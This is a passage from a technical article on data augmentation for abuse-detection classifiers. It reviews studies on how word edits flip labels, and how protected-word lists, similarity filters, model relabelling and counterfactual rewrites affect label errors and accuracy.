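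This works because the correct label remains the most common one. With ten digits, 100 random labels include about ten of each, so adding one label that is certainly correct gives the true digit about eleven labels and each wrong digit about ten. Rolnick and colleagues explain that the random errors push the network's weights in different directions and largely cancel out, while the small surplus of correct labels adds up. They also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits, and the network stayed accurate until the favoured wrong digit was nearly as common as the true one.

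In the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, the wrong labels could depend on the class of an image but not on the image itself. Among the 40 sentences in the example above, however, the wrong label is three times as common as the correct one, and all the errors move the weights in the same direction. The networks' tolerance for random noise is therefore a good reason to expect little damage on other sentences, but no reason to expect them to get these right. Rolnick and colleagues also report that correct labels worked better than noisy ones for the same amount of training data.

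Experiments on text agree that random errors have to be common before they do much harm. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the accuracy of three language models on positive and negative reviews after fine-tuning with randomly flipped labels:

| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
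| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, so individual figures are evidently imprecise. But 3% is far below the flip rates at which the models got much worse. Adding typos to 40% of the reviews changed all three models' accuracy by less than half a point.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the effects of random and more systematic label errors on a model that picks one of several options for a text, such as the department that should handle a complaint. Changing 20% of the training labels to a random wrong option lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Changing them instead to the wrong option that the model was most likely to confuse with the correct one lowered it by 7.4 points.

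Khan and Misri also estimated the drop in performance at an error rate of 3.5%, close to the 3% of copies in the example above. The drop was about 0.1 points for random errors and 1.3 points for the confusable ones. Both estimates interpolate between single training runs, so they show only the rough size of the effect. Unlike the errors in edited copies, even the confusable errors didn't depend on the wording of the text.

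Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, tested both random label errors and errors that depend on the text. When they replaced 70% of the labels on a set of English news texts at random, BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10%. To test errors that depend on the text, they trained a multilingual BERT on Hausa news labelled by keyword rules. One rule labelled a text "Africa" if it named an African country or capital. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels.

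The two data sets aren't fully comparable, because the English one had 108,000 training texts and the Hausa one only 2,045. But Zhu and colleagues also found that, with random errors, the wrongly labelled texts were much harder for the model to fit than the others, so they could stop training before it memorised them. With keyword rules, the model learned correct and incorrect labels at similar rates, probably because the errors followed a pattern.

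Flipped copies follow a pattern, since the wrong label goes with a sentence that still sounds hostile but no longer contains an insult. Methods for handling label noise may not help much. *AlleNoise* (2024) found that several established methods worked very well on artificial noise but failed on real labelling errors.

Flip rates of 5% and 1% will therefore probably change a classifier's overall accuracy or F1 very little. Few posts in an ordinary test set say that someone is a total stranger, so a developer who looks only at the overall score could miss the damage. Pairs such as "She is a total turnip" and "She is a total stranger" are a better test, because a classifier trained on flipped copies is likely to flag both.

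## Keeping edits away from key words and filtering the results

An augmentation program can skip risky edits and discard suspicious copies after making them. The faster checks usually come first, because looking up a word in a list takes almost no time, while comparing two sentence vectors requires running a neural network on every copy. Mou and Lee used four rules about single words to protect their hate-speech data, and Jahan and colleagues filtered whole sentences. Both found very few wrong labels afterwards, but safer edits do not always produce a better classifier.

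### Rules about single words

The first check is a list of protected words, which the program may not change or delete. If "turnip" is on the list, the program can still change "total" to "complete" in "Ignore her, she is a total turnip", but it can't replace "turnip" with "stranger".

Mou and Lee took their list from an earlier study of hate speech on Twitter, which also supplied some of their training tweets. That study's researchers had collected the tweets by searching for known hate terms, so the list probably fits them better than it would fit a random sample of abuse. A general list of hate terms is unlikely to include "turnip", or harmless words that can decide a label, such as "stop" in "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting".

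A longer list protects more key words but leaves fewer words to edit. Once "turnip" is on the list, synonym replacement can't change anything in "You are a turnip". It then produces no copies of the short insults that most need protection.

Negations need a separate rule because they are not hate terms. Mou and Lee banned their programs from adding or deleting negations such as "no" and "not", which prevents "He is not a turnip" from becoming "He is a turnip". The ban doesn't stop a swap from turning "You are clever, not silly" into "You are silly, not clever", because a swap doesn't add or delete any words. A developer who uses a masked-word model also has to ban replacing negations, or the model could change "not" to "really".

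When Mou and Lee replaced words with their word-vector neighbours, they also required the new word to be the same part of speech. They credit this rule to *Augment to prevent* (Rizos, Hemker and Schuller, 2019), another study of augmentation for hate speech. The rule stops "garbage can" from becoming "garbage could", because "can" here is a noun and "could" is a verb. But it mostly prevents bad grammar, since it still allows swaps between "turnip" and "stranger", which are both nouns, or between "hate" and "love", which are both verbs.

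The last rule sets a minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, which Mou and Lee set at 0.8. This excludes loosely related words but not necessarily opposites, which often have similar vectors. Counter-fitted vectors reduce that risk, but according to *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, one group that tried them had mixed results and found far fewer possible replacements.

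### One wrong label in 1,200

Mou and Lee applied these rules to several editing methods, including WordNet synonyms, word-vector neighbours, EDA and misspellings. They also trained a language model to write new posts. They read 100 hateful and 100 legitimate samples from each of six methods and found one wrong label among the 1,200. In that sample, EDA had deleted words that supplied the context, leaving the message incomplete.

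Their 99% confidence interval for the error rate is 0.01% to 0.71%. This pooled figure makes the word edits look more reliable than the evidence supports, because 400 of the samples were misspelled or newly written posts. EDA alone had one error in 200, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. The error also shows a limit of word lists, since deleting several unlisted words can change a message as much as deleting one key word.

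Mou and Lee did not check an unprotected version of the same copies, so we can't tell from their result how many errors the rules prevented. For a separate test, they made more hateful posts with the same methods, read 100 from each method and found no wrong labels. Across the two checks, all 200 hateful posts edited with WordNet were correctly labelled. The only available comparison is with other studies. Jahan and colleagues found wrong labels in 4% to 5% of unprotected WordNet copies of abusive posts, which would mean 8 to 10 errors in 200 posts.

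Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, so the rules probably helped. But the two studies used different posts and different checkers, and they may have changed different numbers of words per post. A fair test would have the same people read protected and unprotected copies of the same posts, without knowing which were which.

### A similarity filter on the whole sentence

A similarity filter needs no list of words. Jahan and colleagues run BERT on the original and on the finished copy, and combine its token vectors into one vector for each sentence. They then calculate the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors, A and B:

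sim(A, B) = A·B / (|A| |B|)

The program keeps a copy, with its inherited label, only if the similarity is above 0.90. Jahan and colleagues chose this threshold by reading the first 500 AskFm posts at several settings. The table shows the share of wrong labels among the copies that passed.

| Method | Above 0.50 | Above 0.70 | Above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonyms | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
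| FastText word vectors | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Masked-word model | 6.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Back-translation | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The lowest figures can't be simple counts out of 500 sentences, because 0.1% of 500 is half a sentence. Still, the drop at 0.90 is large for every method.

Jahan and colleagues then combined the copies from all four methods, applied the filter and checked the labels on four data sets. In each pair below, the first figure is for abusive posts or positive reviews and the second is for benign posts or negative reviews.

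| Data set | Word replacement, unfiltered | All four methods, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| AskFm | 3–5% / 1–1.5% | 0.4% / 0% |
| HASOC | 3.2–5% / 0–1% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| SST1 | 3.5–5% / 0.5–1% | 0.6% / 0% |
| MR | 3–5% / 0–2% | 0.4% / 0% |

The study's abstract gives an error rate of 0.05% after filtering, but the eight filtered rates in this table average about 0.2%. Both are far below the unfiltered rates.

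The filter achieves this by discarding many copies. On AskFm, it kept 497,000 of 623,000 WordNet copies but only 70,000 of the 301,000 from the masked-word model. If 5% of all the masked-word copies had wrong labels, which was the highest rate in the hand check, about 15,000 would be mislabeled. The filter discarded 231,000, so at least 93% of the discarded copies would have had correct labels.

The similarity scores also do not track the flip rates closely. On AskFm, the average similarity to the original posts was 0.94 for WordNet copies and 0.80 for masked-word copies, but both methods flipped 5% of the labels on abusive posts.

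### Reversals that pass and paraphrases that fail

Some of the filter's decisions are clearly right. It rejected "You are stupid" as a copy of the harmless "You were naive", with a similarity of 0.85. Other decisions are odd. It accepted the nonsensical "what fowl growled at claw across the chinese year of the monkey?" as a copy of "What fowl grabs the spotlight after the Chinese Year of the Monkey?", with a similarity of 0.92. It also accepted a copy of a post, at 0.93, after back-translation removed the "not" from "i'm not talking about now". Removing "not" did not change that post's label, but it could change another's.

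The underlying difficulty is that reversing a sentence often takes one word, while an honest paraphrase may change most of them. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives an example with the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human annotators gave the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" a similarity of 0.96. Cao compared the headline with this paraphrase and with its own negation, using nine models that turn sentences into vectors:

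| Compared with the headline | Similarity across the nine models | Models that would pass it at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.82–0.95 | 3 |
| Negation | 0.93–0.97 | 9 |

A filter set at 0.90 would therefore always keep the reversal and usually discard the paraphrase. This example is worse than average. The models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation in about 77% of cases among sentence pairs that people had rated as very similar, but only about half the time among pairs rated as roughly similar.

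Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the wording shared by sentence pairs as the number of words they have in common divided by the number of distinct words across both. Typical reversals scored about 0.72 and complete rewordings about 0.06. One reversal changed an instruction from withholding a study drug from patients with chest tightness to administering it, yet the two sentence vectors had a similarity of 0.96.

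The vectors do contain some information about the reversal. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words, the two best of nine model configurations scored a random paraphrase higher than a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because the comparison used only ten pairs of each kind per task. The best threshold also depended heavily on how many words the two sentences shared, so no single threshold worked well for all pairs.

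This partly explains why a filter can work better on word edits than on paraphrases. Copies with one replaced word all share about the same amount of wording with their originals, so differences in similarity depend more on which word the program chose. But they also depend on the length of the sentence. Suppose that a sentence vector is simply the average of its word vectors, that these all have the same length, and that different words have unrelated vectors. Replacing one word out of l with an unrelated word then gives:

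sim = (l − 1) / l

For the four-word "You are a turnip", the similarity is 0.75, and the filter rejects the copy. For the 20-word comment about the kettle, the similarity is 0.95, so the filter accepts any single replacement, including "stranger" for "turnip". BERT's vectors depend on context and are not simple averages, but longer sentences probably dilute an edit in a similar way.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) illustrates this dilution with a sentence of about 40 words saying that extra funding may be available for a grants programme. Adding the harmless words "very well" after "may" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave a higher similarity of 0.98. A similarity filter is therefore most useful for short insults, which word-list protection can leave without any copies, and least useful for an insult in a long comment.

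### What filtering did for the classifier

Jahan and colleagues trained BERT on each version of the data and tested it on unedited text. The first row of the table gives accuracy and then F1 in percent, and the other rows give the change in each in percentage points. TREC is a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they ask for.

| Training set | AskFm | HASOC | SST1 | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
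| Originals only | 91.1 / 91.0 | 83.3 / 83.1 | 89.0 / 88.0 | 86.5 / 86.3 |
| WordNet | 0.0 / +0.1 | 0.0 / +0.1 | 0.0 / +0.1 | 0.0 / +0.1 |
| WordNet, filtered | +0.2 / +0.2 | +0.2 / +0.2 | +0.2 / +0.2 | +0.2 / +0.2 |
| FastText | +0.1 / +0.1 | +0.1 / +0.1 | +0.1 / +0.1 | +0.1 / +0.1 |
| FastText, filtered | +0.3 / +0.2 | +0.3 / +0.2 | +0.3 / +0.2 | +0.3 / +0.2 |
| Masked-word model | −0.2 / −0.3 | −0.3 / −0.2 | −0.3 / −0.2 | −0.2 / −0.2 |
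| Masked-word model, filtered | +0.5 / +0.5 | +0.3 / +0.3 | +0.3 / +0.3 | +0.3 / +0.3 |
| Back-translation | +0.5 / +0.5 | +0.4 / +0.5 | +0.5 / +0.3 | +0.4 / +0.3 |
| Back-translation, filtered | +0.6 / +0.6 | +0.6 / +0.6 | +0.6 / +0.6 | +0.6 / +0.6 |
| All four methods | +0.1 / +0.1 | +0.1 / +0.1 | +0.1 / +0.1 | +0.1 / +0.1 |
| All four methods, filtered | +0.9 / +0.7 | +0.9 / +0.7 | +0.9 / +0.7 | +0.9 / +0.7 |
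| GPT-3 | +1.6 / +1.5 | +1.6 / +1.5 | +1.6 / +1.5 | +1.6 / +1.5 |

Filtering raised every score. Among the single methods, it helped most with the masked-word model, the only one that made the classifier worse without filtering. Filtering the combined copies raised accuracy by 0.8 points on every data set. GPT-3, whose copies needed no filter, did best on every data set.

The differences are small, however. The AskFm test set has about 2,000 posts, so the 0.2-point gain in accuracy from filtering the WordNet copies is about four posts. The study also gives the unaugmented classifier's F1 on AskFm as 90% in one table and 91% in another, a discrepancy larger than any gain from word replacement on that data set.

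The gains are also strangely uniform. On all four data sets, GPT-3 raised accuracy by exactly 1.6 points and F1 by 1.5, while the filtered combination raised accuracy by exactly 0.9 points and F1 by 0.7. Gains from separate training runs on such different texts would normally vary more, and Jahan and colleagues do not explain the pattern, so the table is weak evidence for the size of any effect.

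A second experiment on AskFm found larger gains. Without augmentation, the classifier had an F1 of 92% on a validation set (data held back for tuning). With five copies of each post, F1 was 92.1% without the filter and 94.1% with it. GPT-3 reached 95.3%. More than five copies brought almost no further improvement with the older methods, filtered or not.

GPT-3's copies and the filtered copies both had very few wrong labels, so GPT-3's advantage probably comes from variety. Jahan and colleagues plotted the sentence vectors and found that GPT-3's copies covered about 19% more space than the originals. Copies from the older methods covered about 5% more, with or without the filter, which can remove bad copies but can't add new kinds of abusive language.

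Other evidence is less favourable to language models. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) added about 30,000 artificial examples to 1,000 labelled posts. Simple augmentation methods were often preferable to generative models, and combining the two tended to work best. For hate directed at people's origin, religion or disability, augmentation raised F1 by more than 10%.

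### Selective Text Augmentation

In 2022, Guo and colleagues proposed a way to protect words without a hand-written list. Their method, Selective Text Augmentation, uses the four word roles to decide which words each operation may touch:

- Selective replacement exchanges words for similar ones but spares the Gold words, which are both common in a class and close in meaning to its name.
- Selective deletion removes words but also spares the Gold words.
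- Selective insertion adds synonyms of any words except Venture words, which are common in the class but unrelated to its name.
- Positive selection keeps only the Gold words and scatters some Trivial words and punctuation among them.

If a text has too few words that an operation may edit, the program picks the rest at random, and these can still include Gold words.

With 50 training examples, the whole method reached an average accuracy of 64.8% on five topic and sentiment data sets, compared with 58.4% for EDA and 59.8% for a version of EDA that took its synonyms from word vectors. Guo and colleagues also tested each operation separately on three of the data sets, and those results suggest that the gain came from something other than protecting key words. The table gives average accuracy.

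| Operation | Random, 50 examples | Selective, 50 examples | Random, 100 examples | Selective, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 41.8% | 41.0% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Deletion | 42.1% | 41.4% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| Insertion | 40.6% | 42.0% | 55.5% | 54.8% |
| Positive selection | – | 48.5% | – | 56.6% |

Every kind of editing improved on the accuracy without augmentation, which was 35.9% with 50 examples and 49.5% with 100. Sparing the Gold words did slightly worse than editing at random with 50 examples and slightly better with 100. Guo and colleagues suggest that their program identifies the roles more accurately when it has more labelled text. That is plausible, but differences of about one point could also be due to chance.

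Most of positive selection's lead came from long film reviews. On these, it reached 75.1% with 50 examples, compared with 62.7% for the best random edit. On the other two data sets, it led by just over two points. With 100 examples, its lead on the film reviews disappeared.

A long film review usually contains many words that reveal the writer's opinion, and a newsgroup post about electronics may mention several components. Losing one such word rarely makes the label wrong, so protecting these words could prevent few label errors. Positive selection removed most of the words unrelated to the class, which probably helped by making the useful ones easier to learn from a handful of examples.

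This interpretation fits an earlier experiment from 2021, in which Guo and colleagues tried the opposite rule and replaced the class-indicating words with synonyms. With 500 examples, average accuracy was 40.1%, compared with 42.8% for random replacement. With 2,000 examples, replacing the class-indicating words was slightly more accurate. So neither sparing the most informative words nor replacing them clearly beat choosing words at random, while keeping only those words again worked well.

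The survey *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) points out that a method's safety, the probability that it preserves the label, does not determine how much it helps. It gives the example of random swaps and deletions, which have improved classifiers more than synonym replacement and insertion despite being less likely to preserve labels. Unsafe edits can add useful variety or stop a classifier from relying on any one word.

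Protecting key words can still be worthwhile for abuse detection, because an insult with one key word is much easier to flip than a long review. An average accuracy score can also hide the damage, as the example of "Ignore her, she is a total stranger" showed. But the ablation gives reason to doubt that overall accuracy will improve just from sparing the words that a program considers important. Positive selection would also be a poor choice for insults, because it could reduce "Ignore her, she is a total turnip" to little more than "turnip", still labelled as abuse, and teach the classifier that the word is abusive on its own.

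### Do protected words become triggers?

Protecting any word carries the same risk. The word stays in every copy while the words around it change, so it becomes the one constant feature of the abusive examples. A classifier might then learn to flag any post that contains the word. If the word is "turnip", that would include "I roasted a turnip" and a complaint about being called a turnip.

Classifiers can learn such shortcuts. The Chinese news classifier that Guo and colleagues studied treated "team" as a sign of sport, even in a sentence about education. In a smaller example from Jahan and colleagues' error analysis, their classifier flagged a harmless question about what would make someone immediately dislike another person, apparently because of the word "dislike". Neither classifier was trained on augmented data, so these cases don't show that protecting key words makes the problem worse.

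Protecting a word changes its count very little when the program edits lightly. Suppose "turnip" occurs in ten abusive posts and ten harmless ones about cooking, and the program makes four copies of each abusive post. If it protects the word, the training set has 50 abusive and 10 harmless posts containing "turnip", so 83% of them are abusive. If it doesn't, EDA removes the word from about 4% of the copies, as in the comment about the kettle, and the share is still 83%. The imbalance comes from copying only the abusive posts. Making four copies of each harmless post too would return the share to 50%.

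Leaving key words unprotected is also a poor way to prevent shortcuts. If "turnip" becomes "stranger" and the copy keeps its label, the classifier learns less about "turnip" but more about "she is a total", which is a worse sign of abuse. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe this effect with a simple linear model. One feature, x₁, determines the label, while another, x₂, only tends to occur with it. If the classifier sees x₁ clearly, it gives x₂ no weight. If random noise with variance s obscures x₁, and all the other quantities in the model are set to one, the weights become:

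weight of x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s)
weight of x₂ = s / (3 + 2s)

Without noise, the weights are 1 and 0. With s = 3, both are one third, so the classifier relies on the irrelevant feature as much as on the relevant one. Editing a key word is like adding noise to x₁, and editing any other word is like adding it to x₂.

Kaushik and colleagues tested the idea on text in which people had marked the words that justified the label. They replaced either the marked words or all the others with random words, trained a classifier on the result and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

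| Task and classifier | Words replaced | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, simple linear-type classifier | marked | about −11 | about −28.7 |
| Film reviews, simple linear-type classifier | all others | about −10 | +1.5 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, BERT | marked | about −20 | −21.3 to −31.5 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, BERT | all others | −6.2 | −2.3 to −5.5 |

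For the film reviews, the unfamiliar text was Yelp reviews. Keeping the marked words and scrambling everything else did no harm there, although the objection predicts that it would. Selective Text Augmentation also transferred fairly well. When Guo and colleagues trained on one collection of news and tested on another, it averaged 62.1%, compared with 58.0% for EDA with word-vector synonyms. It did worse in only one of the six pairings.

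These results apply only partly to abuse detection. "Excellent" is praise for both restaurants and films, but "turnip" can be an insult in one post and a vegetable in another. Kaushik and colleagues also had people mark the important words. The pattern disappeared when they chose the words using a trained model's attention scores, so an automatic list may not have the same benefit.

Mou and Lee trained their classifier with a logit-pairing penalty, which partly addresses the objection because it should stop the classifier from treating one group's name as a stronger sign of hate than another's. But a classifier could satisfy the penalty by flagging every mention of either group as hate, and the penalty does nothing about ordinary insults.

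The most direct test would be to train one classifier on protected copies and another on unprotected ones, then compare them on harmless sentences that contain the protected words, such as HateCheck's quotations and negated threats. Neither Mou and Lee nor Guo and colleagues ran that comparison. Until someone does, the safer course is to copy harmless posts that contain the protected words as often as abusive ones, and to collect such posts where the training set has none.

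## Giving the edited sentence its own label

Protected words and similarity filters are meant to keep the original label correct after an edit. In relabelling, a developer instead lets the program edit freely and then gives each copy a new label. When "Ignore her, she is a total turnip" becomes "Ignore her, she is a total stranger", the copy enters the training set as harmless. The pair is more useful than either sentence alone, because only one word can account for the different labels. But the person or model that supplies the new label can get it wrong.

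### A trained model as the labeller

Relabelling with a model takes four steps:

1. The developer trains a classifier on the original sentences and their human labels.
2. The augmentation program makes the edited copies.
3. The trained classifier, now the labelling model, computes a probability for each class of each copy.
4. A new classifier trains on the originals with their human labels and on the copies with their predicted ones.

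The developer can store either the most probable class or the probabilities themselves. With two classes, let q be the labelling model's probability that a copy is abusive and p the new classifier's. The loss on that copy is:

loss = −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so the new classifier learns to match the labelling model's probabilities as well as its predicted classes. This is useful for borderline copies. If the labelling model gives "Ignore her, she is a total beginner" a 0.4 probability of being harmful, the new classifier is trained to give it 0.4 too. With a plain class label, it would be trained to treat the sentence as clearly harmless.

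### Relabelling after heavy editing

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss*, compared inherited with predicted labels on GLUE, a collection of English language tasks. Their program blanked out 40% of each sentence, which would be about three words of the turnip sentence, and filled the gaps with BERT's most probable words. A BERT model fine-tuned on the task then predicted the labels as probabilities. The table shows results on the development sets, labelled examples held back for tuning.

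| Task | No augmentation | Inherited labels | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 59.7 | 48.8 | 62.8 |
| Sentiment | 93.1 | 91.5 | 93.3 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 87.0 | 79.2 | 87.5 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 69.7 | 65.3 | 72.2 |
| Average, including four other tasks | 83.5 | 78.1 | 84.5 |

The scores for grammatical acceptability are correlations multiplied by 100, where 0 is no better than guessing. The other three tasks use accuracy.

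Augmentation with inherited labels made results worse on every task. With predicted labels it helped slightly, although the gain of 0.2 points on sentiment is smaller than the normal variation between training runs. Grammatical acceptability suffered most from inherited labels, probably because almost any word in a sentence can be a key word for that task, whereas many words in a film review can change without affecting its sentiment. Yi and colleagues give the example "She is my daughter". When they blank out "She", BERT's top five suggestions include "He", and "He is my daughter" is no longer acceptable.

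### How weighting magnifies a wrong label

These losses look like strong evidence against inherited labels, but they come from an unusual training method. Yi and colleagues don't count all the versions of a sentence equally. They give more weight to the versions with a higher loss:

weight of a version = exp(loss/λ) / sum of exp(loss/λ) over all versions of the sentence

The method trains on the least favourable weighting of the copies so that the model performs well under any weighting. A larger value of the setting λ makes the weights more even. If every label is correct, the weighting focuses training on the copies that are hardest for the classifier to label.

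But a mislabelled copy also has a high loss. Suppose a sentence has three versions with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0, and λ is 1, as in the experiments. The exponentials are about 1.1, 1.1 and 20.1, so the third version gets 20.1/22.3, or 90% of the weight. With equal weights it would get a third. Yi and colleagues used five versions of each sentence. If four had losses of 0.1 and one had a loss of 3.0, that one would still get 82%.

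For a plain class label, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the stored label. With λ = 1, the weight is therefore proportional to 1/p. A loss of 3.0 means that p is about 5%. If the stored label is "abusive" and the sentence is "Ignore her, she is a total stranger", a low p is correct, but the lower it is, the more weight the wrong label gets.

The comparison shows that wrong labels are very damaging when a program replaces 40% of the words and then gives more weight to the copies that fit their labels worst. It doesn't measure the damage from replacing 5% of the words and weighting all copies equally. Yi and colleagues also trained with equal weights, apparently using predicted labels, but they don't report results for equal weights with inherited labels. With equal weights, relabelled copies raised the average from 83.5 to 84.1 on the development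 sets, but only from 79.6 to 79.7 on the test sets.

*FlipDA* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to ordinary editing. The researchers used EDA on a task with 32 training examples, in which a classifier decides whether one text follows from another. In one copy, EDA deleted "rabies" from a report of a rabies case, so it no longer followed from the report that someone had confirmed a case of rabies. The researchers then found the wrong labels by hand and tried two repairs. The table shows accuracy for two large pretrained models.

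| Training set | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 61.4% | 82.0% |
| With EDA copies | 58.3% | 77.4% |
| Mislabelled copies replaced by their originals | 59.4% | 80.8% |
| Mislabelled copies given correct labels | 61.1% | 83.4% |

Correcting the labels recovered nearly all of the loss for ALBERT and more than all of it for DeBERTa. It also worked better than removing the bad copies, which suggests that a flipped copy with the right label has some value for training. Zhou and colleagues warn that the corrections were subjective. For example, they labelled every incomprehensible copy as "does not follow". They offer the experiment as an illustration rather than proof.

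### When the labelling model makes more errors than it fixes

The accuracy of a hand-corrected label depends on the person correcting it. When a model assigns the label instead, its mistakes end up in the training data, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate predictions can mislead training.

The size of the problem depends on how well a model labels sentences whose label has just flipped. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) measured this in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They trained classifiers on about 1,700 film reviews and tested them on other reviews, first in the original wording and then after people had edited them to reverse the opinion. A simple word-based classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), correctly labelled 80.0% of the originals but only 51.0% of the reversed reviews, so it would label flipped copies no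 better than chance. BERT correctly labelled 87.4% of the originals and 82.2% of the reversed reviews.

Even BERT could add more wrong labels than it removes. If r is the share of copies whose label has flipped, inheritance mislabels exactly that share. A labelling model with an error rate of e on unflipped copies and f on flipped ones mislabels this share:

(1 − r)e + rf

For BERT, e is 12.6% and f is 17.8%. If 5% of the copies have flipped, relabelling every copy leaves 12.9% with wrong labels instead of 5%. Relabelling reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than about 13% of the copies have flipped. With 19,000 training reviews, e falls to 6.8% and f to 11.7%, which lowers the break-even point to about 7%.

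These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because a copy that differs by one word from a training sentence is easier to label than a new review. The errors may also do less harm when the developer stores probabilities. But the calculation may explain why relabelling helped when the program replaced 40% of the words, and why it may not help with light synonym replacement, where at most 5% of the labels were wrong.

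Relabelling fails most predictably where the labelling model relies on a single word. Suppose a masked-word model turns "I hate GROUP" into "I love GROUP". Röttger and colleagues' BERT classifier classified only 21.7% of such praise correctly, so it would label most of these copies as hateful, the same label they would have inherited from the original. A classifier that treats "turnip" as proof of abuse would correctly relabel the copy in which "stranger" replaces "turnip", but it would also mark "She is not a total turnip" as abusive. A new classifier trained on these labels would then learn the same mistake from more examples.

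The inherited label can also reflect information that the copy lacks. Anuchitanukul and colleagues describe a study of 250 Wikipedia comments in which 5% of the labels changed, mostly from non-toxic to toxic, when annotators could see the title and the previous comment. If an annotator labelled "Same to you" as toxic after seeing the conversation, a model given only the edited copy cannot recover that judgment.

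### Language models as labellers

A large language model needs no training on the developer's data, so it can label copies even when the originals are too few to train a good classifier. Hakimi and colleagues paid a tenth of a cent per comment for GPT-5.2's labels in 2026, and at that price relabelling 8,000 copies would cost about $8.

The models are accurate enough to help, depending on how the developer uses them. The four that Wang and Song tested in 2026 had a balanced accuracy of about 96% on HateCheck. In the earlier example, 3% of the 8,000 copies had inherited a wrong label. If the developer replaced every label using a model that mislabels 4% of the copies, slightly more labels would therefore be wrong than before.

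The developer could instead keep a copy only when the model agrees with the inherited label. If the model is right about 96% of both the flipped and the unflipped copies, the results are:

| | Copies kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Inherit every label | 8,000 | 240 |
| Replace every label | 8,000 | 320 |
| Keep only where the labels agree | about 7,460 | about 10 |

Even if the model missed a quarter of the flips because the flipped copies still sound hostile, only 60 wrong labels would remain. The check would discard about 7% of the copies, while Jahan and colleagues' similarity filter discarded about three quarters of the copies their masked-word model produced. HateCheck is deliberately difficult, so a good model might do better on ordinary copies.

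High scores on public test sets can be misleading, though. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, found that an early version of ChatGPT often labelled text better than classifiers trained for the task, especially on HateCheck. It did much worse than those classifiers on a sexism data set published after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers suspect that the older test sets were in the model's training data. A developer should therefore compare a labelling model with human judgments on a few hundred of the edited copies, using the same guidelines that the annotators followed for the originals.

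Some recent augmentation methods don't include such a check. In *Transplant Then Regenerate*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write text before and after a sentence, then write a new sentence to fit between them. A question about the diameter of the galaxy becomes one about the number of stars in the Milky Way. The new sentence keeps the old label, which is correct here because both answers are numbers, but the method relies on the model's instructions to keep the label correct. In their comparison, back-translation changed a film review's praise of a "thrill ride" to "alarming ride" but kept the positive label, which shows how an unchecked label can become wrong.

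### People who flip the label on purpose

A counterfactual edit is a small change that someone makes to a sentence to reverse its correct label. The developer stores the edited sentence with the new label. This differs from the accidental flips discussed so far, which the developer has to repair.

Kaushik and colleagues asked two crowdworkers to rewrite each of 2,500 film reviews so that a positive review became negative or the reverse. Each rewrite had to be coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected every rewrite over four weeks and rejected about 2%, mostly because the opinion had stayed the same or the text was spam.

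Many of the edits were ones that a synonym program could not make. One editor turned praise into sarcasm by putting "realistic" in quotation marks. Another changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", and a third raised the star rating at the end. The two editors of a review often changed different parts of it. On a scale where 100% means identical positions, their edits overlapped by 42% in the shortest reviews and 16% in the longest. A long review evidently has no single set of key words, which is another reason to expect protected-word lists to work better for short insults than for long texts.

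The pairs help because editors leave irrelevant words unchanged. In the original reviews, "horror" appeared mostly in negative ones and "romantic" mostly in positive ones, so the word-based classifier learned to use both as evidence. After editing, each word appears in both a positive and a negative version of the same review, and the association disappears. Pairing an abusive original with a harmless edit would likewise remove the association between "Ignore her, she is a total" and abuse, which forms when copies that have become harmless keep the abusive label.

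Kaushik and colleagues compared 1,700 reviews plus their 1,700 rewrites with 3,400 ordinary reviews. The table shows accuracy.

| Test text | BERT, ordinary | BERT, with rewrites | SVM, ordinary | SVM, with rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% | 85.1% | 83.7% |
| Rewritten film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% | 54.3% | 87.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
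| Tweets | 79.3% | 82.9% | 61.2% | 66.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% | 81.8% | 87.6% |

Training with the rewrites slightly lowered accuracy on familiar text. Across five types of classifier and three kinds of unfamiliar text, it raised accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

### Are the edits worth more than new examples?

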